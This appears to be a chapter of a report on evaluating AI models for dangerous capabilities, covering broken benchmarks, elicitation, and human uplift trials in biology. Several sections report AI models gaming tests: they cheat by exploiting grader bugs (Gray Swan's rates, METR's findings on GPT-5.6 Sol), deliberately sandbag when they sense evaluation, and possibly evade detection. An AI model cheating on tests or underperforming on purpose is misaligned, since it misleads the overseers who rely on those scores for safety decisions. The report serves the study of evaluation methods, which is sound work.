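The 138 problems were ones that a strong model kept failing. Broken problems are more common in that group, so the rate across all 500 is probably much lower. Still, the 82 broken problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If their tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer working only from the instructions would score no more than 83.6%. A model could score higher if it had seen the expected solutions. OpenAI found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, and it has stopped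 using the benchmark.

SWE-bench Pro, which was meant to be an improvement, has similar problems. According to the news site NeuronFeed, OpenAI found serious faults in about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks.

These are ordinary programming tests, but the same fault in a test of dangerous capabilities would produce false reassurance. Suppose a developer plans to add safeguards if a model passes 55% of tasks. The model can do 60% of them, but one task in six is broken, so it scores 50% and the developer concludes that no safeguards are needed. Designers can reduce this risk by having several people solve each task independently and confirming that the grader accepts every sound solution. Checking against a single reference solution is not enough, because a test can accept that solution and reject other correct ones.

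### Tasks that reward no work

The opposite fault is a task that a model can pass without having the ability being tested. In 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley examined eight benchmarks for AI agents and showed that an agent could score points on them without doing the tasks. One simple precaution is to run an agent that does nothing and confirm that it scores zero, although this will not catch subtler loopholes.

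Evaluators also need to know how often models cheat when they can, because a loophole can exist without the highest-scoring models having used it. Gray Swan measures this across 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. With differences this large, the same loophole could greatly inflate one model's score and barely change another's, which would make even their ranking unreliable.

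In a cybersecurity test, a model that breaks the scoring system may have shown a dangerous skill, though perhaps not the one the designer wanted to measure. Evaluators should record the exploit as a separate finding, because marking the attempt as a failure discards evidence of ability, and marking it as a pass credits the model with work it did not do.

### How cheating changed GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

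METR, a nonprofit research group, ran into this problem when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. It does not measure how long the model itself runs (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

To estimate it, METR combines human completion times for a set of software tasks with the model's results on the same tasks, and fits a curve. One way to write the curve is

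P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If β is 1, a model with a ten-hour horizon succeeds at about 91% of one-hour tasks and 9% of hundred-hour tasks.

METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same agent software. It defines cheating as gaining credit by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. Its estimate of Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated the cheating attempts.

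To see why, suppose that β is 1 and that a model tries ten 12-hour tasks, solving four honestly, cheating on four and failing two. The table compares the resulting horizons with METR's estimates for Sol.

| Treatment of cheating | Invented case: tasks passed | Invented case: horizon | METR's estimate for Sol | 95% interval for Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 4 of 10 | 8 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
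| Discard | 4 of 6 | 24 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | 8 of 10 | 48 hours | Over 270 hours | Not given |

In the invented case, how four attempts are treated changes the horizon by a factor of six. The effect on Sol was larger. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, while counting those attempts as successes pushed the estimate far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

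METR normally counts cheating as failure. This is probably the best way to estimate a lower bound on capability, because it credits the model only with tasks it solved honestly. But the model might have been able to solve some of the other tasks without cheating, so a developer cannot use a lower bound to argue that the model lacks a dangerous capability.

METR considered none of the three figures robust, but still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That may well be right, but the conclusion rests mostly on evidence from outside the test, namely the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared with METR. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

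METR adds that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Fixing the environments, stating the rules more clearly and rerunning the affected tasks might therefore have narrowed the range. Choosing a scoring rule afterwards cannot show how the model would have scored on those tasks without cheating.

### Reading the logs

METR could calculate three figures only because it knew which successes came from cheating, which a pass rate alone would not have shown. Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators should systematically examine the log of each attempt, which records what the agent received, what it did at every step, and how the grader judged the result. The log should include the grader's instructions and decision, because the grader may have made the mistake.

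Many of the collected errors made models look weaker than they were. In some evaluations, faulty tool use accounted for at least half of the failed tasks, and adding missing tools often raised performance by more than 10%. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, caused METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. Overly strict grading on another benchmark, CORE-Bench, underestimated Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%.

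Kirgis and colleagues also studied the logs of τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent deals with simulated airline customers. They found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused the benchmark to understate by nearly 50% how often agents completed the same task five times out of five. Such a measure is very sensitive to small faults. If a fault spoils one attempt in ten at random, a perfect agent will complete all five only 59% of the time.

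Evaluators can also find signs of danger in the logs of failed attempts. Under pass/fail scoring, an agent that completes nine steps of a ten-step attack and fails the last gets the same score as one that never started. For a developer who wants early warning, how far the agent got matters more than its score.

How evaluators should read the logs depends on what they want to know. If they are looking for a rare and serious act, such as an agent deleting a database, a few confirmed cases may be enough, so the search should miss as little as possible and people can discard the false alarms. Correcting a score is more demanding because evaluators need accurate counts of undeserved passes and undeserved failures, which means also checking a sample of the attempts that looked normal.

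Kirgis and colleagues argue that building better tests is not enough, because no designer can anticipate every shortcut, and the record so far supports this. A more serious difficulty is the effort of reading the logs. A single attempt can run to thousands of actions, so evaluators often use other models to search the logs, and those models also make mistakes. Logs may also become less revealing. Sol's cheating was fairly overt, and METR warns that if later models show far fewer such faults, they may have learned to evade detection.

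### Saturation, human baselines and replacement items

Even a test with sound tasks and honest scores becomes less useful as models improve. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, explains why. It estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. METR's curve has the same form, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon as the ability.

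For a given value of a, the information a question provides about a model's ability is proportional to P(1 − P). This is 0.25 when the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly and about 0.01 when it has a 99% chance. Evaluators would need about 25 questions at 99% to learn as much as they learn from one at 50%. A saturated test consists almost entirely of questions that the best models nearly always answer correctly.

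Designers can delay saturation by including tasks of graded difficulty, some well beyond current models. Human baselines can rank hard tasks before any model has solved one. They also provide a reference point for scores, as the experts' average did on the virology test, and can expose broken tasks, since a task that every competent person fails may be flawed. But they are expensive. Having three people each complete ten 12-hour tasks takes 360 hours of skilled work. The human ranking is also an imperfect guide to what models find difficult, because a pop-up window that a person closes without thinking can stop an agent completely.

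Item response theory could reduce the cost of running a test. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied it to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. For several of the benchmarks, about ten questions, chosen adaptively for each model, were enough to recover the full score, which cut the cost by 97 to 99%. Most of the variation between models on these benchmarks was in refusal strictness, truthfulness and how they handled harm in context. Researchers would still have to show that the same saving is possible in tests of dangerous capabilities.

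If it is, evaluators could keep more of their items in reserve, which would help with leaks. To check for a leak, they can write new private items to the same specification and compare a model's scores on the old and new items. A model that gets 85% on the old items and 70% on the new ones has probably seen some of the old ones, provided the two sets are equally hard. Evaluators can compare the difficulty by giving both sets to human volunteers, or to an older model whose training ended before the first set became public. They will also need to keep writing new items, because testing a model through its developer's servers exposes the questions to the developer.

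## Drawing out what a model can do

Even a sound task with an accurate grader can produce a low score if elicitation is weak. When Glazunov and Brand (2024), security researchers at Google's Project Zero, reran Meta's CyberSecEval 2 with their Naptime software, GPT-4 Turbo scored 100% on part of the test where Meta had published an average of 5%. Several things changed between the two scores. The tasks also gave partial credit, so the 5% does not mean that the model exploited one flaw in twenty.

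Meta's prompt contained a whole program and required an answer in a fixed format, with no room for reasoning. Glazunov and Brand let the models reason, gave them tools for reading code, running scripts and watching the program run, and used software to check each answer. They also varied the number of attempts.

| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
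|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Most of GPT-4 Turbo's gain came from the reasoning and tools, since 20 attempts with the old prompt reached only 0.20. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from the same set-up, probably because smaller models struggle to use several tools in sequence. An evaluator who dropped the tools after trying them on GPT-3.5 Turbo would have seriously underestimated GPT-4 Turbo.

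GPT-4 Turbo's perfect score did not mean it was dangerous. Every test program contained a flaw, whereas much of real security research is finding the right place to look. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) accepts that the model lacked dangerous cyber abilities but argues that Meta's tests could not have shown this.

### Refusals, prompts, tools and budgets

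Evaluators usually deal with refusals first. If a model can do 70% of a set of tasks but refuses 40% of them at random, it scores 42%. Developers can avoid the problem by testing a "helpful-only" version, which has no refusal training. In 2025, Anthropic ran its cyber tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on both a helpful-only version and the released one. Outside evaluators often have only the released model, so they have to find wording that gets past its refusals. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues point out in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) that people keep discovering new wording that works. A failure with known methods is therefore weak evidence about what attackers will manage later.

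Small changes to a prompt can also greatly affect how well a model performs. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence to their prompt saying that the task involved exploiting a flaw, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. An evaluator who writes prompts in the voice of a novice may therefore underestimate what the model can do.

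Anthropic improves its prompts by studying failed attempts and writing new prompts to address them. This is a good method as long as evaluators do it on separate practice tasks. Otherwise they may fit the prompt to the test items and overstate the model's ability.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cyber results suggest how much specialised tools can improve a model's performance. The model solved none of Anthropic's four network challenges, with 30 attempts at each. With a tool that handled the low-level details of an attack, it extracted all the target data in two of three simulated networks, with five attempts at each. The tasks differed, so the comparison does not cleanly measure the tool's effect. Anthropic did not regard the result as a sign of immediate harm, because the tool did not yet work outside those simulations. The developer has to judge how soon an attacker could build a more general tool.

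Giving a model more time or compute improves its score on some tasks but not others. When Glazunov and Brand doubled the number of steps allowed per attempt from 16 to 32, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on a second set of tasks rose from 0.60 to 0.76, although some of those tasks had an unintended easy solution. Giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet longer to think improved its score on only one of the four LAB-Bench tasks Anthropic used. Evaluators can check whether it helps by running the test at several budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, they have not found the model's limit. A score that has levelled off is more reassuring, although a better tool could still raise it.

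A model can also learn during a long task. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might learn the missing skills from examples and feedback along the way. Testing the components separately would miss this.

All this effort is expensive, and evaluators don't need it for every model. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* accepts easy tests and weak elicitation, provided the developer is testing fully by the time a model crosses a danger threshold. That is sensible for a model far below the threshold, but it is hard to know how far below it is when weak elicitation can hide most of the score it could reach.

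### What zero successes can rule out

Suppose that a model fails a task in all ten of an evaluator's runs. If its true chance of success on each run is *p*, and the runs are independent, it fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual one-sided 95% bound is the value of *p* at which this probability equals 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all ten independent runs, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 26%. A model that succeeds in a quarter of its attempts would fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time.

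An attacker may be able to try many more times than the evaluator did. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 5%, an evaluator who makes ten attempts has about a 60% chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who makes 60 attempts has about a 95% chance of at least one.

| Evaluator's runs, all failures | Highest success rate consistent with them | Attacker's chance over 60 attempts at that rate |
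|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 45% |
| 3,500 | 0.09% | 5% |

To claim with 95% confidence that an attacker has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, evaluators need about 58 runs without a success for every attempt the attacker can make. Few evaluators can do that many runs on long tasks. Testing easier versions of the task can help, because if the model also fails those every time, its success rate on the hard version is much less likely to be just below the upper bound that the failed runs set.

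The same uncertainty affects scores just below a threshold. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to write a program that removes near-duplicate entries from a file. The company would rule out the relevant level of ability if fewer than 20% of attempts succeeded. Four of 30 attempts (13%) succeeded, which Anthropic described as below the threshold but close to it. The 95% upper bound for that result is about 28%, and a model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would succeed four times or fewer in about a quarter of such tests, so the result was not strong evidence that the model's true rate lay below the threshold.

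These calculations assume that attempts are independent, but models often repeat the same mistake, in which case further attempts add little. With Meta's prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.02 to 0.20 over 20 attempts, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rose only from 0.01 to 0.02. Glazunov and Brand attribute this to the greater variety of the GPT models' answers. Using a success rate averaged across tasks can also overstate the benefit of more attempts. Suppose a model succeeds on half the tasks 10% of the time and never succeeds on the rest. Applying its average success rate of 5% to every task would suggest that it solves about 95% of them after 60 attempts at each, but it would solve only about half.

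### When an attacker can keep trying

An attacker can benefit from repeated attempts if failure has few consequences and success is easy to recognise. Someone looking for a flaw in widely used software can run a copy on their own computer, where nobody else will notice failed attempts. They can let a model try thousands of inputs and see at once when the program crashes. Allowing many attempts in a test is therefore realistic for this threat, and limiting the model to one would understate the danger.

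Each failed attack on a live network may alert the defenders. Anthropic says in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card that real systems resist repeated intrusion attempts, but considers failure less of a problem in attacks on web applications, partly because attackers can practise locally. A threat model for cyberattacks should therefore set separate limits for attempts made in private and attempts the target can see.

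In biology, the attacker may not know which of a model's attempts succeeded. Suppose a model produces 60 laboratory plans, each with a 5% chance of being right. The set very probably contains a good one, but a novice who picks a plan at random still has only a 5% chance. Trying them all could take months and use up scarce materials. An expert might be able to recognise the good plan, so the same model would help the expert much more. Evaluators who report the best of many answers assume that the attacker can choose as well as they can.

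Evaluators have another reason to allow several attempts, even if an attacker would have only one. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. As Stein-Perlman recounts, the company expected that someone could easily improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time. On this reasoning, an occasional success shows that the model has the ability and that the evaluators haven't yet found how to elicit it reliably. A model with a 10% success rate would still fail all ten tries 35% of the time.

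By 2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI allowed only one attempt on their tests of AI research. Google DeepMind had done the same on its only test in this area and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score with several attempts and got about 0.72. Neither score is wrong, but seen alone, each gives a very different impression of the model.

### Different scores for the same model

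Anthropic and METR also appear to have got very different results from the same model on RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine-learning engineering tasks. In Anthropic's version of the scoring, 0 means matching a solution supplied at the start and 1 means matching an expert. Stein-Perlman reports that on four of the tasks, the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.21 when Anthropic tested it and 0.51 when METR did.

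Anthropic's account supports only the first of these numbers, and only roughly; the 0.51 comes from Stein-Perlman alone. Anthropic reports an average of 0.2386 for the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet and describes the improvement over the older model as very mild and within the noise. *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* also describes the two models' results as similar.

Anthropic had modified the tasks and said differences in its computing infrastructure made its scores "not directly comparable" with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes the real cause was weaker elicitation. Both may have contributed. By his figures, the gap between the two testers' scores was ten times the gap between the two models' scores, so a reader could easily have mistaken a change in testing for progress in AI.

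Practice has since changed, though unevenly. Under the STREAM standard, developers should report how they elicited a model's abilities, and Anthropic's tests of Opus 5.5 included runs with its safeguards off. RE-Bench itself is now of little use for ruling out ability in the strongest models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, which converts METR's results to pass or fail, gives average scores of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.97 for Opus 4.6. These scores are not comparable with the older ones, which gave partial credit.

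### Further training

If prompts and tools fail, evaluators can fine-tune the model, which means training it further. They may show it examples of good work, or let it attempt tasks and reward the successes. The results are hard to interpret, mainly because training can teach a new ability as well as reveal an existing one.

Greenblatt and colleagues define a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt would make it perform well. A reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the ability itself, so it could ask the model to translate as a professional would but couldn't include a French–English dictionary. By analogy, a large gain after a handful of examples suggests the ability was already there, because a handful is too few to teach much. After a hundred thousand examples, it would be hard to tell whether the model already had the ability or learned it from them.

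Whether this distinction matters depends on the attacker. People who can download a model can train it themselves, so an ability they could cheaply add is part of the danger. If attackers can only send prompts to a developer's servers, evaluators who train the model extensively may overstate what those attackers could do.

Good examples are also hard to find for the abilities that would matter most. Barnett and Thiergart accept that fine-tuning might reveal a model's skill at exploiting known kinds of software flaw, but they see no way to use it for kinds that no human has discovered. Training with rewards requires only a way to recognise success, but the model must succeed occasionally for training to reinforce anything. If the model is right once in a thousand attempts and evaluators collect 640 answers in each round of training, more than half of the rounds will contain no correct answer.

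### Test models with a known hidden ability

Evaluators normally can't tell how much ability their methods have missed. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by building models whose hidden ability they knew. They trained each model to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the strong performance without the password. The usual measure is

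share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 25% when locked, 85% with the password and 79% after elicitation, the method has recovered 54 of the 60 missing points, or 90%.

The experiments covered programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions, explanations of errors in code, and an artificial task. On tasks with long answers, training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice tasks required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. Training on one subject often recovered hidden performance on others, even when each subject had its own password.

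Training on poor examples, such as a weaker model's answers, worked less well. Models trained this way outperformed the weaker model but often remained far below their own hidden level. Greenblatt and colleagues think this weakens Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier Claude. Training by reward recovered most of the hidden programming ability but did poorly on mathematics, where the weak answers were so bad that the model rarely found a correct solution to learn from.

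*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on models of this kind. According to a summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both reveal hidden ability, but only fine-tuning worked for programming. Activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal state while it runs, failed. *The Elicitation Game* also included "circuit-broken" models, which are trained so that their internal state changes, as well as their answers, when the password is missing.

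Le and colleagues found that steering had failed partly because it nudged the internal state without moving it to the right place. Their method compares the model's internal state *h* when it answers honestly with its state when it underperforms. The average difference gives a direction, *v*. At a few chosen layers, they then replace the model's position along that direction with *t*, its average position when honest:

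h → h − (h·v)v + tv

In one small model, the locked position was −28 and the honest position was +68. Accuracy stayed low until the edit had moved the model about 61% of the way, to roughly +31, and then rose sharply. Setting the position to zero covered only 29% of that distance and recovered about a quarter of the lost accuracy.

The method recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions across eleven password-locked models, about as much as fine-tuning did. Adding random noise to the models, which other researchers had proposed for revealing hidden ability, failed on all eleven. On the models released with *The Elicitation Game*, the new method recovered 99% and 94% of the gap for two versions of Mistral-7B but only 44% for Gemma-2-9B. It also worked on three models specialised for programming, but was unreliable on a general one. It failed on a circuit-broken model.

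### Why these results may not carry over

The experimenters had locked the models themselves, so they knew that an ability was hidden and what triggered it. Le and colleagues used the password to record what honest performance looked like. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) objects that an evaluator who has the password doesn't need elicitation. Its method therefore writes the start of the model's answer, which recovers part of the hidden ability, and uses the partly recovered behaviour as a substitute for honest behaviour.

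A substitute may not be enough for a model that nobody deliberately locked. Le and colleagues found that a direction learned from grade-school science questions also worked on the hazardous-knowledge questions in WMDP. But a direction learned from a model that had been told to underperform did not unlock one that had been trained to underperform. If nobody had deliberately locked the model, evaluators wouldn't know how any underperformance arose, or whether the model was underperforming at all.

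Greenblatt and colleagues give further reasons for caution. A natural model's performance might depend on its circumstances in much more complicated ways than a locked model's depends on a password. They had also trained the strong behaviour shortly before hiding it, which may have made it easier to recover. In a small experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards. A natural model might also never produce the occasional good answer that training by reward requires. Password-locked models can only test whether a method finds abilities that some prompt would reveal, not what better tools would add.

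These models are arguably still worth using, because if a method can't recover an ability that evaluators know is there, they have little reason to trust it when the answer is unknown. Success on these models is weaker evidence that a method will work on others. Le and colleagues adopt the view that editing a model's internals gives something closer to an upper bound on its ability than prompting does, but their failures on the circuit-broken model and on Gemma show that the estimate can still fall well below what the model can do.

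### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

Weak elicitation is usually an accident, and evaluators can reduce it with more effort. Sandbagging is harder to address because the model's behaviour works against the measurement. For misuse, the main danger is a model that underperforms for evaluators but performs fully for an attacker, since a model that underperformed for everyone would give the attacker little. Evaluation awareness matters because it could produce this difference.

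Le and colleagues built a small model that shows how large the effect could be. They rewarded it for wrong answers when the prompt suggested an evaluation and for right answers otherwise, then tested it with wording it had not seen in training. It scored 85% when the prompt gave no sign of an evaluation and 4% when it did. Random guessing on four-option questions would give about 25%, so the model must have been able to give many of the correct answers it avoided. Their method recovered 99% of the gap. The experiment shows that a model can learn to respond to the general idea of being tested, but it does not estimate how often ordinary training produces such behaviour.

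Evidence about natural models is less direct. Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 often voiced suspicion that they were being tested, but what models express may be more or less than what they recognise. A model may also recognise a test without underperforming on it.

Anthropic has also looked for signs of underperformance. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes the company's description of a check on 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests. The transcripts came from two partly trained versions of the model, the final version, and a helpful-only version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each one for refusal, deliberate inaccuracy, low helpfulness, or any sign that the model had considered these.

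If 1% of transcripts contained visible signs of sandbagging, a sample of this size would almost certainly include some of them. There would be a 37% chance of missing them all if only one in a thousand did. The sample might also leave out the few tests that matter most to a decision. The check also works only if another model can see the signs. Anthropic considers it unlikely that a model would sandbag without ever mentioning it in its reasoning, but thezvi doubts that developers can count on this in future.

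A more direct check would give the model the same tasks in two forms that differ only in how much they resemble a test. If the score drops in the more test-like form, evaluators know they have underestimated the model. If the scores match, the model may have recognised both forms as tests, so evaluators should also train it briefly on good examples and see whether its score jumps. A jump would be evidence of hidden ability, but the model could still have hidden ability without one, particularly in skills that no human can demonstrate.

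## Checking biology tests against laboratory trials

Even if evaluators draw out everything a model can do, its score does not measure how much a person could achieve with its help. The person has to ask useful questions, notice wrong answers and, in biology, do the physical work. Trials with human participants measure this more directly.

Two teams published studies of this kind in February 2026, both using models from mid-2025. On computer-based tasks, novices with models were more than three times as accurate as novices with only the internet. In a laboratory, novices with models were no more likely to complete the main project.

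### Biology tasks on a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench. One cohort of ten people, mostly from fields such as English, psychology and film, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between questions with models and questions without. A second cohort of 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming skills did the coding and planning tasks. Most of them did a single task, either with models or without. Participants with models could consult several at once, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The longest task had a 13-hour limit.

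After adjustment for differences between people and questions, accuracy rose from about 5% without models to over 17% with them. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. But the interval is for an odds ratio, which is different from a ratio of accuracies. If *p* is the chance of a correct answer, the odds are

odds = p / (1 − p)

Accuracies of 5% and 17% correspond to odds of 0.053 and 0.205. The odds ratio is therefore about 3.9, which is close to the published figure given that both percentages are rounded. The ratio of the accuracies is only 3.4.

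That simpler ratio is what Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose as the main measure of uplift. Their uplift ratio is

U = performance with the model / performance without it

An uplift ratio of 1 means the model made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means it doubled performance. The odds ratio and the uplift ratio are similar when success is rare, but they diverge as success becomes more common. An odds ratio of 4.16 would raise a 5% success rate to 18%, an uplift ratio of 3.6, but a 50% success rate to 81%, an uplift ratio of 1.6. Comparing Zhang and colleagues' study with a trial that reports success rates therefore requires converting the figures to the same measure.

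The gains were large on most of the tests. Average scores rose from 5.1% to 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test and from 10.4% to 41.3% on a test about working with human pathogens. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The comparison favours the novices, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices had up to 90 minutes on tests such as the virology one.

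Models did not help on Long-Form Virology, a task in which participants planned a virology project in several stages. People with models averaged 53.4% and people without them 58.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models had little to add because every participant had been given the key research paper. If that is right, a good part of the uplift on other tasks came from help with finding information, and a model would be less useful to an attacker who already had the right sources. But the evidence for this is thin, because only 15 people are listed for the task and the instructions accidentally left out something the original grading scheme required.

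The study's main weakness is that ten people answered most of the questions. With about 200 questions, the researchers could measure the effect on those ten fairly well, but ten people are a poor sample of novices. Most of the ten were also on-site staff, and some participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts.

### Models that do better without the novice

Zhang and colleagues also tested the models on their own, and on most of the tests the best model outscored the novices who were using models. On a test of molecular biology techniques, the best model scored 49.2% and the novices scored 25.3%, so the novices could have nearly doubled their score by copying the model's answers. On LAB-Bench, the best model scored 60.5% and the novices scored 42.2%.

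One reason may be that participants trusted the models too little. About 83% of those with access to models reported at some point that they had checked a model's output, and participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Checking is normally a good habit, but novices lose marks when they overrule a correct answer.

The pattern did not hold on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, where novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. A test of the model alone can therefore overestimate or underestimate what a person will achieve with it. For this reason, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every uplift study include three conditions: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model.

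### Biology tasks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the 153-person laboratory trial that CSIS cites. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had four hours of training in using models, but no laboratory instruction beyond safety. They then worked in the laboratory for eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, and could attempt each task as often as they liked.

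The five tasks were harmless, but together they resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core steps were cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), and producing a virus that does not cause disease. The other two tasks were pipetting and measuring how much RNA was present.

Hong and colleagues registered the trial's main outcome before participants began work, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and advised on the design, but had no authority over it.

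| Task | Succeeded with internet only (of 76) | Succeeded with models (of 77) | Uplift ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| RNA measurement | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
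| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

Only nine people completed the core sequence, five without models and four with them. Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant.

The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without them. When Hong and colleagues counted only the 128 people who had attended at least 35 sessions, the gap widened to 79.7% against 62.5% and became statistically significant. That analysis is less reliable than the full one, because the people who drop out may differ between the two groups. People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average.

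Hong and colleagues then divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. More people reached each step with AI models than without them, except for the final step of molecular cloning. These results are weaker evidence of a benefit than 22 separate experiments would be, because somebody who reaches the fifth step of a task has also reached the first four, so a small early lead can show up at every later step. Using a statistical model that accounted for the order of the steps, they estimated the probability that AI models helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

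The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in skill between people. They estimated that AI models would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered outcome. The average also depends on which tasks are included. Because 78% of people managed the pipetting without an AI model, even perfect help could not have raised the ratio on that task above 1.3.

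The results also provide a real example of steps that depend on each other. Multiplying the internet group's success rates on the three core tasks predicts that 1.2% of people would complete all three, but 6.6% did. The trial's design explains part of the difference, because people had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. Allowing for this raises the prediction to only 2.2%.

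### What the trial was large enough to detect

The core result is easy to misread as evidence that models do not help. To see why it isn't, suppose that models really did double the chance of completing the core sequence, from 6.6% to 13.2%. The number of people needed in each group to detect a difference between two success rates is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

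Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with models. The value of z₁ sets how often the test would report a benefit when there is none, and is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test, the kind Hong and colleagues used. The value of z₂ sets the trial's power, its chance of detecting a real effect, and is 0.842 for 80% power. The calculation is then

n = 6.18 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.00436 ≈ 250

The researchers would have needed about 250 people in each group, but they had about 77. The table gives the group size needed to detect other effects, along with the power of a trial with 77 people in each group to detect them.

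| True uplift ratio | Success rate with models | People needed per group for 80% power | Power with 77 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.42 | 9.4% | About 1,180 | 16% |
| 2 | 13.2% | About 250 | 40% |
| 3 | 19.8% | About 78 | 79% |
| 5 | 33.0% | About 25 | Over 99% |

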